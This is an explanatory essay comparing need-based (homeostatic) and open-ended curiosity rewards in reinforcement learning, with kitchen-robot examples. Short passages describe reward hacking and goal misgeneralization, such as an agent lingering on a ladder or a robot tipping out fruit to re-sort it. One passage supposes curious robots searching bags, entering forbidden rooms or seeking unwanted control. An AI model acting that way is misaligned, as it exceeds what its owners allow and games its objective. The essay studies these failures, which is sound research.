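# Separating needs from open-ended learning drives in the reward of artificial agents

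## Reward, needs and the wish to learn

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and it gradually changes its behaviour to collect more of it. A designer can reward the agent for meeting a need, which is a condition that the designer or nature has set for the agent to reach or keep, such as a charged battery. A designer can also reward it for learning, which means finding something new or getting better at a skill. Hunger and curiosity seem to be the animal counterparts, and psychologists have long asked whether they are fundamentally one kind of motivation or two. The question is also practical for artificial agents, because someone has to write the reward function, the rule that produces the number.

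A household robot might have to keep its battery near 80 percent, sort fruit for its owner, and learn about a kitchen it has never seen. This example adapts one from *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024), in which a robot has to keep its battery charged, sort fruit into containers, and collect images of fruit.

### How reinforcement learning works

At each moment the robot is in a state, which consists of everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as where the robot is, how full its battery is, and which fruit is on the counter. The robot takes an action, such as rolling forward or gripping an apple. The action changes the state, the reward function outputs a number, and the cycle repeats. Training adjusts the robot's policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

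What training favours is the return, the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less. If $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, the discounted return is

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. At 0 only the next reward counts, and close to 1 distant rewards count almost in full. In a task that never ends, a value below 1 also keeps the sum of discounted rewards finite, provided the rewards are bounded.

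Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 for each piece of fruit it sorts and nothing for anything else, and its battery is almost empty. It can sort two more pieces and run out of power, or spend three steps at the charger and then sort ten. With gamma at 0.9, carrying on gives a return of 1.9 and charging first gives about 4.7. With gamma at 0.5, carrying on gives 1.5 and charging first gives about 0.25. So a far-sighted robot goes to the charger even though its reward function doesn't include the battery.

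The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state under its policy, and a value function gives the value of every state. Standing next to the charger with an empty battery earns no reward, but that state has a high value because the agent can soon recharge and earn reward by sorting. Most reinforcement learning algorithms estimate values and use the estimates to choose actions or improve the policy.

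The arithmetic above assumes that the robot knows where its actions lead, which it doesn't in a new kitchen. If it always carries fruit to the one bowl it has found, it may never discover the better containers in the cupboard, but if it opens cupboards all day, the fruit stays on the counter. Textbooks call this the trade-off between exploration and exploitation, and nobody has a fully satisfactory general solution. A simple remedy is to have the agent act at random on a small share of steps. Another is an exploration bonus, an extra reward for whatever is unfamiliar. The two remedies can produce similar behaviour, so it is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a robot is curious. It may explore a kitchen because of the way it picks actions, even if it gets no reward for learning.

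### The robot's three reward signals

A reward function returns one number per step, so everything the designer wants from the robot has to end up on a single scale. The kitchen robot has three candidate signals:

- A battery signal pays for any fall in the distance between the charge and 80 percent (homeostatic reward, in the language of the field). Charging from 30 percent to 50 earns 20 points, and overcharging from 80 to 95 costs 15.
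- A sorting signal pays 1 for each piece of fruit that reaches the right container.
- A learning signal pays whenever the robot's predictions about the kitchen improve, for instance about what is behind a door or whether a bowl slides or tips when pushed.

The battery signal has a set point, and charge above or below it counts as worse. The sorting signal is harder to classify. It stops when the counter is clear, but the owner may keep buying fruit, and a designer could just as well reward the clear counter as each sorted piece. The learning signal has no final state as long as the house still holds something the robot could predict better.

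However, learning does not have to be open-ended. Baldassarre and colleagues use "need" for any objective that a designer hardwires into the robot, and they distinguish two kinds. The charged battery is a homeostatic need. The set of fruit images, which the robot uses to train an internal classifier, is an epistemic need, meaning one concerned with knowledge. A designer who fixes the size of the image set rewards learning only until the set is complete. The harder case is the open-ended learning drive, which rewards gains in knowledge, skill or control however much the robot has already gained.

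### Two questions

Much of the disagreement about needs and curiosity mixes two questions. The descriptive question is whether need-driven and learning-driven motivation are different kinds of thing, or whether one is a form of the other. It concerns animals and agents as they are, and evidence from biology and psychology is relevant to it. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis approach it through evolution and conclude that no hard and fast feature separates the two. On their account, reward signals lie along a continuum, according to how directly and simply the rewarded behaviour is linked to evolutionary success. Eating would be near one end and play near the other.

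The design question is whether a reward function should compute a need signal and a learning signal separately, weight them separately, and limit them by different rules. The relevant evidence is engineering evidence about whether the robot learns faster, sorts better, or does less damage. Standard theory is little help because, as Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) point out in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, it takes the reward as given and leaves the choice to whoever builds the model.

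Knowing whether needs and curiosity differ in kind does not settle whether to separate them in an agent's reward. Even if Barto and colleagues are right that hunger and curiosity both exist because they helped animals to reproduce, a robot designer could still have good reasons to keep the battery signal and the learning signal apart. The two signals depend on different measurements and fail in different ways, and the owner may want the robot to stop exploring when there are guests but keep charging as usual. A designer who thinks needs and curiosity differ in kind may still add the signals together, because the algorithm takes only one number.

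Yoshida and colleagues, for example, hold a view about design that leaves the descriptive question of what curiosity is mostly open. They build reward from the body's needs alone, but they regard this reward as complementary to intrinsic motivation. Intrinsic motivation means doing something for its own sake, which in machine learning mostly means reward for novelty or for learning. They note that an agent that has found water must keep drinking there while it looks for food, and that intrinsic motivation can help with the search.

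The distinction between needs and open-ended drives matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers and users want, because only needs have a point beyond which more brings no further reward. A robot at 80 percent charge gets no more reward from its battery signal by charging further, while a robot rewarded for learning can always gain by opening one more door. Baldassarre and colleagues say such a robot might, for example, search a personal bag, break fragile objects or enter a forbidden room. A far more capable system with the same kind of reward could seek knowledge and control that people would much rather it did not have.

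### Ends and means

A terminal goal is one that an agent or a person wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one wanted as a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) illustrates the difference with a woman named Alice, whose AI assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. Her choice looks the same whether she prefers the taste of vegetables or dislikes them and eats them for her health. In the second case, the helpful response is to find her a healthier ice cream.

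In reinforcement learning, the distinction corresponds to the one between reward and value. Reward is given for ends, and the value function credits means with the reward they lead to. The robot above, with its nearly empty battery, treated charging as a means. It would have gone to the charger under many other goals too, a small example of instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to call for the same means.

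Whether something is terminal or instrumental also depends on whose goals we consider. The owner wants sorted fruit and values the robot's knowledge of the kitchen as a means to that. If the designer rewards the robot directly for that knowledge, it becomes an end in the robot's training. Evolution seems to have done something similar with both needs and curiosity. Marklund and colleagues mention this as a common explanation in evolutionary biology for why the desires for food and for play both appear to be hardwired, although both relate to genetic fitness only indirectly. The contrast between terminal and instrumental therefore cannot by itself separate needs from learning.

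Rewarding a means as if it were an end can go badly wrong, and Marklund and colleagues give a small example in which even a slight mistake is ruinous. An agent moves through three states. The common state gives no reward, and the agent usually has to wait a long time before it can leave. Next comes the instrumental state, which gives a reward of −1 per step, and then the terminal state, which gives a large reward $M$ and sends the agent back to the common state. The best policy is to keep cycling through the states, but the agent can also choose to stay in the instrumental state. Suppose the designer's reward function is correct except that it gives $M/20$ in the instrumental state, as a reward for getting close. If $M$ is 100 and the average wait is 100 steps, cycling earns about 1 per step under this faulty reward, while staying in the instrumental state earns 5. An agent that maximises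 the faulty reward therefore stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average.

The general result concerns a reward function that mixes the true reward $r$ with the value function $V$ as $(1-\beta)r + \beta V$, possibly rescaled or shifted by a constant. For any fixed share $\beta$, however small, the policy that is best under the mixed reward gets that worst average if the prize is large enough and the wait long enough. Marklund and colleagues prove this only for the three-state example. They expect the same problem wherever high-reward states are hard to revisit and the agent can freely revisit states with high value but low reward. One of their illustrations is an agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 to play the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, using a reward function learned from human feedback. The agent had to cross a ladder to reach a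 key. The learned reward was high for climbing the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung.

A kitchen can have both properties. Fruit arrives once a day, but the robot can open a drawer at any time. Rewarding the robot only for improved predictions gives some protection, because a drawer stops producing reward once the robot knows what is in it. But a house has many drawers, and people keep putting new things in them, so the robot can keep getting this reward.

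### What training pays for and what the agent pursues

"The agent seeks reward" can mean that training changes the policy so that reward goes up, which is close to a definition of reinforcement learning. It can also mean that the trained agent has reward as its goal, in the sense that it would choose reward over finishing the task if it could have only one. This second meaning is a claim about what training produces, and it may be false.

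Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that a trained agent will probably have reward as a minor goal at most. Suppose a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts trash in the can. The press strengthens the computations that were active in the robot's network at the time, which are mostly for spotting trash, grabbing it and dropping it in. Plans about the button played no part, so the press doesn't strengthen them. Later the robot may become clever enough to understand the button. By then its behaviour aims at getting trash put away, and pressing its own button would train it to stop doing that. Turner limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly without a learned model of the world.

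One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that reliably accompanies reward, such as reaching the trash can, and that evolution selected for reproductive fitness without producing animals that have fitness as their goal. This reply shows that reward-seeking is not guaranteed, but it gives much weaker support for the claim that reward-seeking is unlikely. An agent that chooses among plans by comparing their predicted rewards is much closer to the reward-seeking picture Turner rejects.

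There is better evidence for a narrower claim, that an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward function. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal. In an experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent learned to reach a coin in a video game, and the coin was always at the end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and often missed the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. In training, it learned to follow an expert partner that knew the order. When a new partner visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following and collected negative rewards, although it had never been rewarded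 in training for visiting a wrong sphere.

The training objective makes some difference to whether an agent learns the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares two objectives. The first, maximizing average reward over many environments, can allow goal misgeneralization because a wrong goal that fails only in rare environments hardly lowers the average. The second minimizes worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the best possible reward in an environment and the reward the agent gets. The researchers prove that this second objective prevents goal misgeneralization in their formal setting. In their grid-world experiments, current regret-based methods did better than training on randomly varied environments, but did not always find the policy that minimizes worst-case regret.

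Two separate signals in the kitchen robot's reward function do not guarantee that it learns two separate goals. If every charger in the training kitchens stood beside a window, the robot may have learned to go to windows when its battery is low. If a designer removes the learning signal when the robot leaves the factory, the robot may still open drawers, because the trained policy no longer depends on the reward function.

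## Rewards that come from needs

In *Principles of Behavior* (1943), the American psychologist Clark Hull gave one of the best-known scientific accounts of the idea that animals act to meet bodily needs. Quantities such as body temperature and blood sugar have an ideal level, called the set point. Hull called a departure from that level a "need" and the push to act that it produces a "drive". According to his drive-reduction theory, animals learn to do whatever reduces a drive. When a hungry rat presses a lever and gets food, the drop in its hunger strengthens the habit of pressing.

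Hull's theory dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s. Keramati and Gutkin (2014) explain in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* that the theory had trouble with some ordinary facts. Animals eat and drink before they lack anything. A light that signals food becomes rewarding, and so does money, although neither reduces a drive. Food injected into a vein reduces an animal's deficit, but the animal doesn't find it rewarding. Experiments on exploration also counted against the theory as an account of all motivation.

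Keramati and Gutkin combined Hull's theory with reinforcement learning. Their model, homeostatic reinforcement learning, keeps Hull's claim that reward comes from a fall in drive and uses a learning algorithm to find which actions cause such falls. It can also account for money and the light, because the algorithm assigns value to anything that leads to later reward. The model also avoids a circularity. If behaviourists defined reward as whatever animals seek, they could not use reward to explain what animals seek. Homeostatic reinforcement learning instead defines reward in terms of physiological stability, which researchers can measure separately.

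### From internal state to reward

The model describes the agent's body at time $t$ by a list of numbers $H_t = (h_{1,t}, \dots, h_{N,t})$, one for each regulated variable, and gives each variable a set point $h_i^*$. The drive is the distance between the two:

$$D(H_t) = \left( \sum_{i=1}^{N} |h_i^* - h_{i,t}|^{\,n} \right)^{1/m}$$

The exponents $n$ and $m$ are free parameters. With both at 2, the drive is ordinary straight-line distance. The reward for a step is the fall in drive over that step:

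$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

*Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017), a survey, points out that any agent whose rewards come from its needs must be able to sense its internal state. For example, a robot gains reward for charging when its battery is low and loses reward for charging when the battery is nearly full. If it couldn't read its battery level, it would get different rewards for the same action in what looked like the same situation.

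The kitchen robot's battery is measured in tens of percent, with a set point of 8 and a drive equal to the squared deviation from it. (For a single variable only the ratio $n/m$ matters, so this is the case $n=4$, $m=2$.) Charging from 4 to 5 lowers the drive from 16 to 9 and gives a reward of 7. Charging from 7 to 8 lowers it from 1 to 0 and gives a reward of 1. Charging from 8 to 9 raises it back to 1 and gives a reward of −1. The same amount of charge therefore earns a larger reward when the battery is further below the set point, and charging past the set point brings a penalty.

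The first of these effects depends on the exponents. If the drive were the plain distance to 80 percent, each tenth of charge gained below that level would earn the same reward. Satiation would remain, but recharging a nearly empty battery would be no more urgent than recharging a slightly low one.

Keramati and Gutkin choose $n > m > 1$, which has two further consequences. First, an unmet need reduces the reward for meeting another. Suppose the robot also regulates its motor temperature, which is 4 units from its set point. With $n=4$ and $m=2$, charging from 4 to 5 now earns about 4.3 instead of 7. Keramati and Gutkin compare this with evidence that hunger suppresses sexual behaviour. Second, the robot is risk-averse. At a charge of 6, it earns 3 from a guaranteed tenth of charge, but only 2 on average from a coin toss between two tenths and nothing.

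### Why this reward keeps the agent near its set points

An agent that maximises its return under this reward also minimises its deviation from the set points over time. To see why, write $D_t$ for $D(H_t)$ and add up the discounted rewards over $w$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{w-1} \gamma^t r_t = (D_0 - D_1) + \gamma (D_1 - D_2) + \gamma^2 (D_2 - D_3) + \dots + \gamma^{w-1}(D_{w-1} - D_w)$$

Each drive between the first and the last appears twice. $D_1$ has the coefficient $-1$ from the first bracket and $+\gamma$ from the second, which makes $-(1-\gamma)$. $D_2$ has $-\gamma$ and $+\gamma^2$, which makes $-\gamma(1-\gamma)$, and so on. Keramati and Gutkin consider paths that end at the set point, so $D_w = 0$ and the sum becomes

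$$\sum_{t=0}^{w-1} \gamma^t r_t = D_0 - (1-\gamma) \sum_{t=0}^{w-1} \gamma^t D_{t+1}$$

The agent can't change $D_0$, because that is the drive it starts with. As long as $\gamma$ is below 1, the factor $1-\gamma$ is positive, so the agent can raise its return only by lowering the discounted sum of later drives.

In *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021) prove that the equivalence between maximising value and minimising discounted drive also holds in continuous time, for bodies that keep running down, as a battery does. The value of a state is $V = d + \ln(\gamma) J$, where $d$ is the current drive and $J$ is the discounted total of all future drive. Since $\ln(\gamma)$ is negative, the policy that maximises $V$ is the one that minimises $J$. The proof assumes that the internal variables stay within bounds.

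At $\gamma = 1$ the result fails, because the middle terms cancel and the sum is $D_0 - D_w$ whatever happened on the way. Suppose one robot charges from 4 straight to 8, while another first runs down to 1 and then charges to 8, with each change taking one step. The first earns 16, and the second loses 33 and then earns 49, for the same total. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the direct route still earns 16, but the detour earns only 11.1. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the detour earns 15.51, so a far-sighted robot loses very little reward by briefly letting its charge fall close to zero.

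Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals must discount future rewards to stay physiologically stable, and offer this as an explanation of why animals discount. That seems too strong, because the argument depends on basing reward on changes in drive. A designer could instead penalize a robot for its level of drive at every step, and a detour would then bring a larger total penalty even without discounting.

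The result also concerns the best possible policy, and a learning algorithm may behave differently. In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, an agent started 30 units from its set point and moved one unit up or down on each trial. In a million trials it never strayed more than 40 units away, because it was penalized for early steps in the wrong direction before it got far. They report that agents without discounting also avoided extreme deviations. However, the internal state here changed only when the agent changed it. A robot's battery drains by itself and may run flat before the robot has learned anything.

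### What the model explains in animals

The model can explain why an agent acts before it has a deficit. Suppose the robot is at its set point of 8 and is about to start a job that will use 4 units of charge. If it doesn't charge first, its drive goes from 0 to 16. If it first charges to 9, its drive is 1 and then 9, for a total of 10 instead of 16. A robot that has learned how much charge the job uses will therefore accept a small excess now.

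In 1980 Mansfield and Cunningham injected rats with ethanol, which lowers body temperature, every day after the same cue. The temperature drop was clear on the first day and gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the rats got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. They had evidently learned to warm themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin simulated 500 agents that could either start a warming response at the cue or do nothing, and they learned to start it.

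To account for food injected into a vein, Keramati and Gutkin also assume that the brain computes reward from an estimate, based on taste and smell, of how much an outcome will reduce the drive, while the internal state changes by the true amount. They test this against an experiment McFarland published in 1969. Thirsty animals had learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water into the mouth for one group and straight into the stomach for the other. Only the first group took up the yellow key, and its pecking rose and then fell. In the simulation, pecking rises as the agent learns and falls as it becomes sated. Ordinary reinforcement learning produces only the rise, and older homeostatic models produce only the fall.

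The added assumption makes the reward depend on a sensor, which can be wrong. Animals work for saccharin, for example, because it tastes as if it had calories, although it has none. Keramati and Gutkin point out that reward-seeking produces stability only if the sensor's estimates are right on average. A robot whose gauge overstates how much each charge delivers would have the same weakness.

They model overeating by adding a constant bonus $T$ to the reward for very tasty food. With a squared drive, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by $T/(2K)$, where $K$ is the amount each portion adds. Suppose a designer gives the kitchen robot an extra 4 points for every tenth of charge, perhaps to encourage charging. Charging from 8 to 9 tenths now earns 3 points, and charging from 9 to 10 earns 1, so the robot charges fully although its official set point is still 80 percent.

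All these simulations reproduce findings that were already known, and the model has free parameters, so the fit is only moderate evidence. Neuroscience provides some support. Ghrelin, a hormone that signals hunger, excites the dopamine neurons that are thought to carry reward signals, while leptin and insulin inhibit them. Yoshida and colleagues' review adds a 2022 experiment by Grove and colleagues, in which mice learned to prefer fluids that rehydrated them better. But simpler models, which multiply the size of an outcome by the level of deprivation, also make food more rewarding to a hungry animal. A sharper test would use a portion large enough to overshoot the set point. Keramati and Gutkin's model predicts that this portion is less rewarding than a smaller one, while the simpler models predict that reward keeps rising with size. The 2014 paper lists this prediction but does not test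 it.

A more basic objection is that bodies may not have set points. On the "settling point" view, body weight stays stable because opposing influences balance, as they do for the level of a lake, and nothing in the body represents a target. Keramati and Gutkin reply that one can always describe such a system by an energy function whose lowest point serves as the set point. The mathematics then still applies, but the theory is weaker as biology, because we could then find a stable level without learning much about how the body maintains it. The objection hardly matters for robots, because the designer specifies the target.

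### Simulated agents with bodies

In Keramati and Gutkin's framework, the internal state doesn't change when the agent does nothing, so an agent could reach its set point once and then stop acting. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues gave their agent a body that runs down by itself, gets tired and needs sleep, and placed it in a two-dimensional area with resources at fixed locations. After training, the agent's estimate of its future deviation from the set point was lowest near whichever resource it lacked. They show this in maps but don't report success rates.

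In a 2024 follow-up, *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues simulated an agent with two resources, whose set points were 1 and 2. The agent's levels fell below zero while it explored, then settled near the set points in runs of 6,000 to 14,000 iterations. The study tested only one simulated agent and no other reward function, so it shows that such learning is possible but not that it works better than learning with other reward functions.

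*Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, 2021) compared several homeostatic rewards from earlier work on agents that learn to control their own movements with deep neural networks. Reward for the change in drive performed best. This is an engineering reason to prefer the difference form, even if one rejects the argument about discounting in animals.

The most detailed experiment is by Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*. Their agent was a simulated four-legged robot with eight joints, walking around a walled area with ten red and ten blue food balls. In training, each colour supplied one nutrient, and the agent died if either nutrient went too far from its set point. The reward was 100 times the fall in squared distance from the two set points, minus small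 penalties for bad posture and effort. The agent was not rewarded for walking towards food, so it had to learn to do this as a means of keeping its nutrients near their set points. Training ran for 500 rounds of up to 300,000 time steps each.

The researchers then tested the agent as biologists test locusts, by offering only food with a fixed and often unsuitable mixture of nutrients. Some animals eat until their total intake is as close as possible to the ideal combination. Others stop when the excess of one nutrient equals the shortage of the other, and some meet their need for one nutrient and ignore the other. The simulated robot showed all three patterns under the same reward function, depending on which metabolism the researchers gave it. They ran 20 tests for each mixture and counted only the runs in which the agent survived. In another test, they kept the metabolism fixed and weighted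 the blue nutrient up to 16 times as heavily as the red. The agent's behaviour moved gradually from the first pattern towards the third. To predict the behaviour, a designer therefore needs to know the body and the weights as well as the set points.

One deviation from the expected pattern looks like a mild case of goal misgeneralization. In a test where balls of both colours contained the same, mostly red mixture of nutrients, the first type of agent ate far too much red nutrient. Its reward specified how much of each nutrient was enough. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that an agent short of the blue nutrient kept collecting blue balls because they had supplied it in training.

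A designer can also split an agent with several needs into sub-agents. In *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), Dulberg and colleagues gave each need its own sub-agent, which learned from its own reward and competed with the others over the next action. According to the review by Yoshida and colleagues, this was more efficient in complex environments than a single learner. So keeping reward signals separate can help even when they all come from needs.

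A conference abstract, *planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025), reports that simulated foragers plan ahead when resources are sparse, though their objective includes only homeostatic error and a penalty for moving. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) uses the same drive-difference reward for agents that can, in one condition, sense a partner's internal state as well as their own. Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulation, though the 2025 review cites one study on a real robot. Much of the evidence comes from two overlapping groups of researchers around Gutkin and Yoshida.

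### Is a task reward a need?

Sorting fruit has nothing to do with the robot's body, but a designer can write its reward in the same form as that of a bodily need. Suppose the owner says "sort these twenty pieces". The deviation is the number of those pieces still unsorted, and the set point is zero. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each piece it sorts, and no more once all twenty are in their containers. "Sort as many as possible" also gives 1 per piece, but it has no set point, so sorting another piece always brings more reward.

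The two reward functions give the same numbers for the first twenty pieces. If the robot has trained only in kitchens with twenty pieces or fewer, nothing in its training distinguishes the two, and its behaviour at the twenty-first piece depends on how its policy generalises.

With a satiable reward, the total reaches its maximum at some finite amount sorted, whereas with an unlimited reward it keeps rising as more is sorted. Discounting doesn't make an unlimited reward satiable. At one piece per step and $\gamma = 0.9$, sorting forever has a return of only 10, but every further piece still adds something. The same is true if the designer gives a reward of 1/2 for the first piece, 1/4 for the second, 1/8 for the third and so on. The total never exceeds 1, but the robot always gains by sorting another piece.

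The two forms also reward different behaviour once the work is done. Under the unlimited reward, the robot can tip out a bowl of ten sorted pieces and gain reward by sorting them all again. Under a reward for reducing the number of unsorted pieces, it loses 10 as soon as it tips out the bowl, and sorting the fruit again regains slightly less than 10 after discounting. A set point alone does not make the reward safe. If the designer sets a permanently clear counter as the target, the robot loses reward with every delivery of fruit, so it would get more reward if its owner stopped buying fruit.

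Two proposals from 2026 combine bodily and task rewards differently. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) adds an agent's energy deficit and time pressure into one motivational signal, so a deadline counts in the same way as a low battery. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) treats energy, heat and mechanical strain as bounded internal variables separate from task performance, with a weight that sets the relative influence of the two. It suggests that task success may then be unable to make up for severe internal instability.

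A fixed penalty for a flat battery is sure to outweigh a fruit-sorting robot's task reward only if that reward has a limit. If the robot earns 1 for each piece it sorts, without limit, the reward for sorting enough fruit will exceed any fixed penalty. If the task reward stops at 20, a penalty above 20 ensures that no amount of sorting is worth a flat battery.

The boundary between the two forms is less firm when set points can move. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues report that Juechems and Summerfield suggest people pursue even long-term goals such as wealth through a series of intermediate targets, each of which works like a set point. Each target defines how much is enough, but if a person who reaches one always sets a higher one, the series as a whole has no limit. The robot's job also has no limit if the owner keeps raising the target, from twenty pieces to forty and then to sixty. Keramati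 and Gutkin assume fixed set points, but suggest that set points that shift with experience could help explain drug addiction.

"Need-driven" can therefore describe two different kinds of reward function. In Baldassarre and colleagues' broad sense, even sorting as many pieces as possible is a need. In Hull's sense, a need has a set point, and only needs of this kind are guaranteed to satiate. Keramati and Gutkin apply their theory only where a regulated variable exists. They know of no such variable for novelty rewards, and they leave open how the theory might extend to them.

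## Rewards for novelty, learning, competence and control

An experiment that fitted drive reduction badly predated Hull's *Principles of Behavior* by more than ten years. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze. The first group found food at the end from the first day, and its times steadily improved. The second never found food and improved little. The third found no food until the eleventh day, then caught up with the first group and even ran faster. These rats had evidently learned the layout during the ten days without food but had no reason to show it until food appeared. Psychologists call this latent learning.

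The experiment is weaker evidence than it may seem. *Tell me why*, an article on episodic memory, points out that getting out of the maze was itself a small reward. The rats also may not have found learning rewarding, because an animal can learn a layout just by walking around in it.

Harry Harlow's experiments with monkeys are better evidence that an activity can be its own reward. Harlow and two colleagues put a mechanical puzzle in the cages of eight rhesus monkeys for two weeks. The monkeys learned to solve it even though they got no food for doing so. Zviran's *Monkeys Driven by Non-Biological Intrinsic Drive*, a summary of the experiment, reports the conclusion that the monkeys had a "3rd drive" that was not inferior to the two already known. In 1954 Butler and Harlow reported that monkeys in dimly lit quarters quickly learned to solve puzzles in order to look through a door into the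 next room. According to a textbook from Macmillan, a toy train in that room was a strong incentive and a bowl of fruit was a weaker one, which suggests that the monkeys were not looking for food.

Hull tied drives to bodily deficits, and nothing in the body runs low when a monkey has no puzzle, so adding a drive to manipulate things and another to look at them would fit poorly with his theory. White (1959), in *Motivation reconsidered*, reviewed earlier research and made the argument general. He proposed that animals and people have a motive to deal competently with their surroundings, which he called effectance motivation, and that it does not come from any bodily need. Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019) trace the idea back to Robert Woodworth, who wrote in 1918 about the "pleasure of being a cause".

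White gave no formula for how much reward an effect should bring. Researchers in artificial intelligence have since written many formulas for rewards of this general kind. These formulas differ most in what, if anything, makes the reward run out.

### Novelty

The simplest learning reward depends on how often the agent has been in a state. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, use the formula

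$$r(s) = -\log_2 \frac{N(s)}{\sum_{x} N(x)}$$

where $N(s)$ is the number of times the agent has been in state $s$ and the sum counts its visits to all states. With logarithms to base 2 the reward is in bits, and one bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If the kitchen robot has spent 50 of its first 100 steps at the sink and 1 in the pantry, the sink gives a reward of 1 bit and the pantry 6.6.

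This reward does not run out as the kitchen becomes familiar, because it depends on the share of time the robot spends in each place, not the total. Once the robot has spent equal time in eight places, each gives 3 bits per visit, however often the robot has been there. Another common bonus, $1/\sqrt{N(s)}$, shrinks as the number of visits $N(s)$ grows, from 1 on the first visit to 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth.

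Even the second bonus can last indefinitely if the designer describes states in enough detail. Twenty objects that can each be in ten places have $10^{20}$ arrangements, so if the state includes every object's position, the robot can keep earning novelty rewards by rearranging them. Mantiuk and colleagues saw a related failure in an agent that learned its own description of its surroundings from images. The description changed a little as the agent learned, so familiar places kept registering as new. The agent went back and forth among a few states and encountered less variety than agents with the other rewards.

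### Prediction error and the noisy television

A second kind of reward depends on how wrong the agent's predictions are. The agent predicts its next observation and gets a reward equal to the squared error:

$$r_t = \lVert \hat{o}_{t+1} - o_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{o}_{t+1}$ is the predicted observation and $o_{t+1}$ is the actual one. If the robot expects a bowl to slide 10 centimetres when pushed and it slides 13, the reward is $(13 - 10)^2 = 9$. As the robot learns how the bowl moves, the reward from pushing it falls towards zero and something else becomes more rewarding.

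This works as long as the robot can learn to predict what it sees. Suppose it watches a light that is equally likely to be on or off at each step, and codes the two outcomes as 1 and 0. The best possible prediction is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so the robot gets a reward of 0.25 at every step, forever. A television showing static acts like thousands of such lights. It keeps giving reward after every bowl and drawer has stopped, so the best policy under this reward ends with the robot watching the television. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem. An ordinary kitchen contains milder versions, such as boiling water or leaves moving outside the window.

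One way to keep a robot from being drawn to television static is to have it predict only those features of the world that it can affect. It then ignores the static, because nothing it does changes it. But if the robot has a remote control, the television becomes interesting again, because the robot can control when the picture changes but not what appears.

In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues tested something close to this in the first large-scale study of curiosity without task reward. They trained agents in 54 environments, including many Atari games, with prediction error as the only reward. The agents did surprisingly well at many of the games. One reason is that losing a life usually sends the player back to the start, which the agent can already predict. Game designers also tend to put something new behind each obstacle. When the researchers added a television to a simulated maze and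 let the agent change the channel, its progress towards the end of the maze slowed greatly.

Later that year, Burda and others introduced random network distillation, which uses a different prediction target. A neural network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers. A second network learns to predict that list from the same observation, and its error is the reward. The list depends only on the current observation, so chance in what happens next does not directly cause errors. The error is large for unfamiliar observations and falls as the agent sees more like them, which makes it a rough substitute for a count.

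The researchers tested the method on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which an agent acting at random almost never scores. With the novelty reward added to the game's own points, the agent averaged about 8,000 points, compared with about 4,700 for human players. The researchers believed it was the first method to beat the human average on this game without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. The game suits the method unusually well because its points come from going through new rooms.

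### Information gain and learning progress

The noisy television attracts the agent because the agent is rewarded for prediction errors. Rewarding it for improving its predictions should avoid this, and there are two main versions of this reward.

Information gain measures how much an observation changes the agent's model. Mantiuk and colleagues define it for an action $a$ in state $s$ as

$$r(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{s}'}\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big( p(S' \mid s, a, \hat{s}') \,\|\, p(S' \mid s, a) \big) \right]$$

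The second distribution in the brackets gives the agent's current probabilities for the next state, and the first gives those it would have after also seeing the outcome $\hat{s}'$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how much the two differ, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages this difference over the outcomes the agent expects.

This reward almost disappears as the robot watches the random light. Suppose the robot starts by giving on and off equal probability and updates by counting, as if it had already seen the light once on and once off. Its first real observation raises the probability of the state it saw to two in three, a gain of 0.08 bits. After 50 observations of each state, one more gives less than 0.0001 bits. The light is still unpredictable, but the robot has learned that on and off are equally likely and has nothing else to learn about it.

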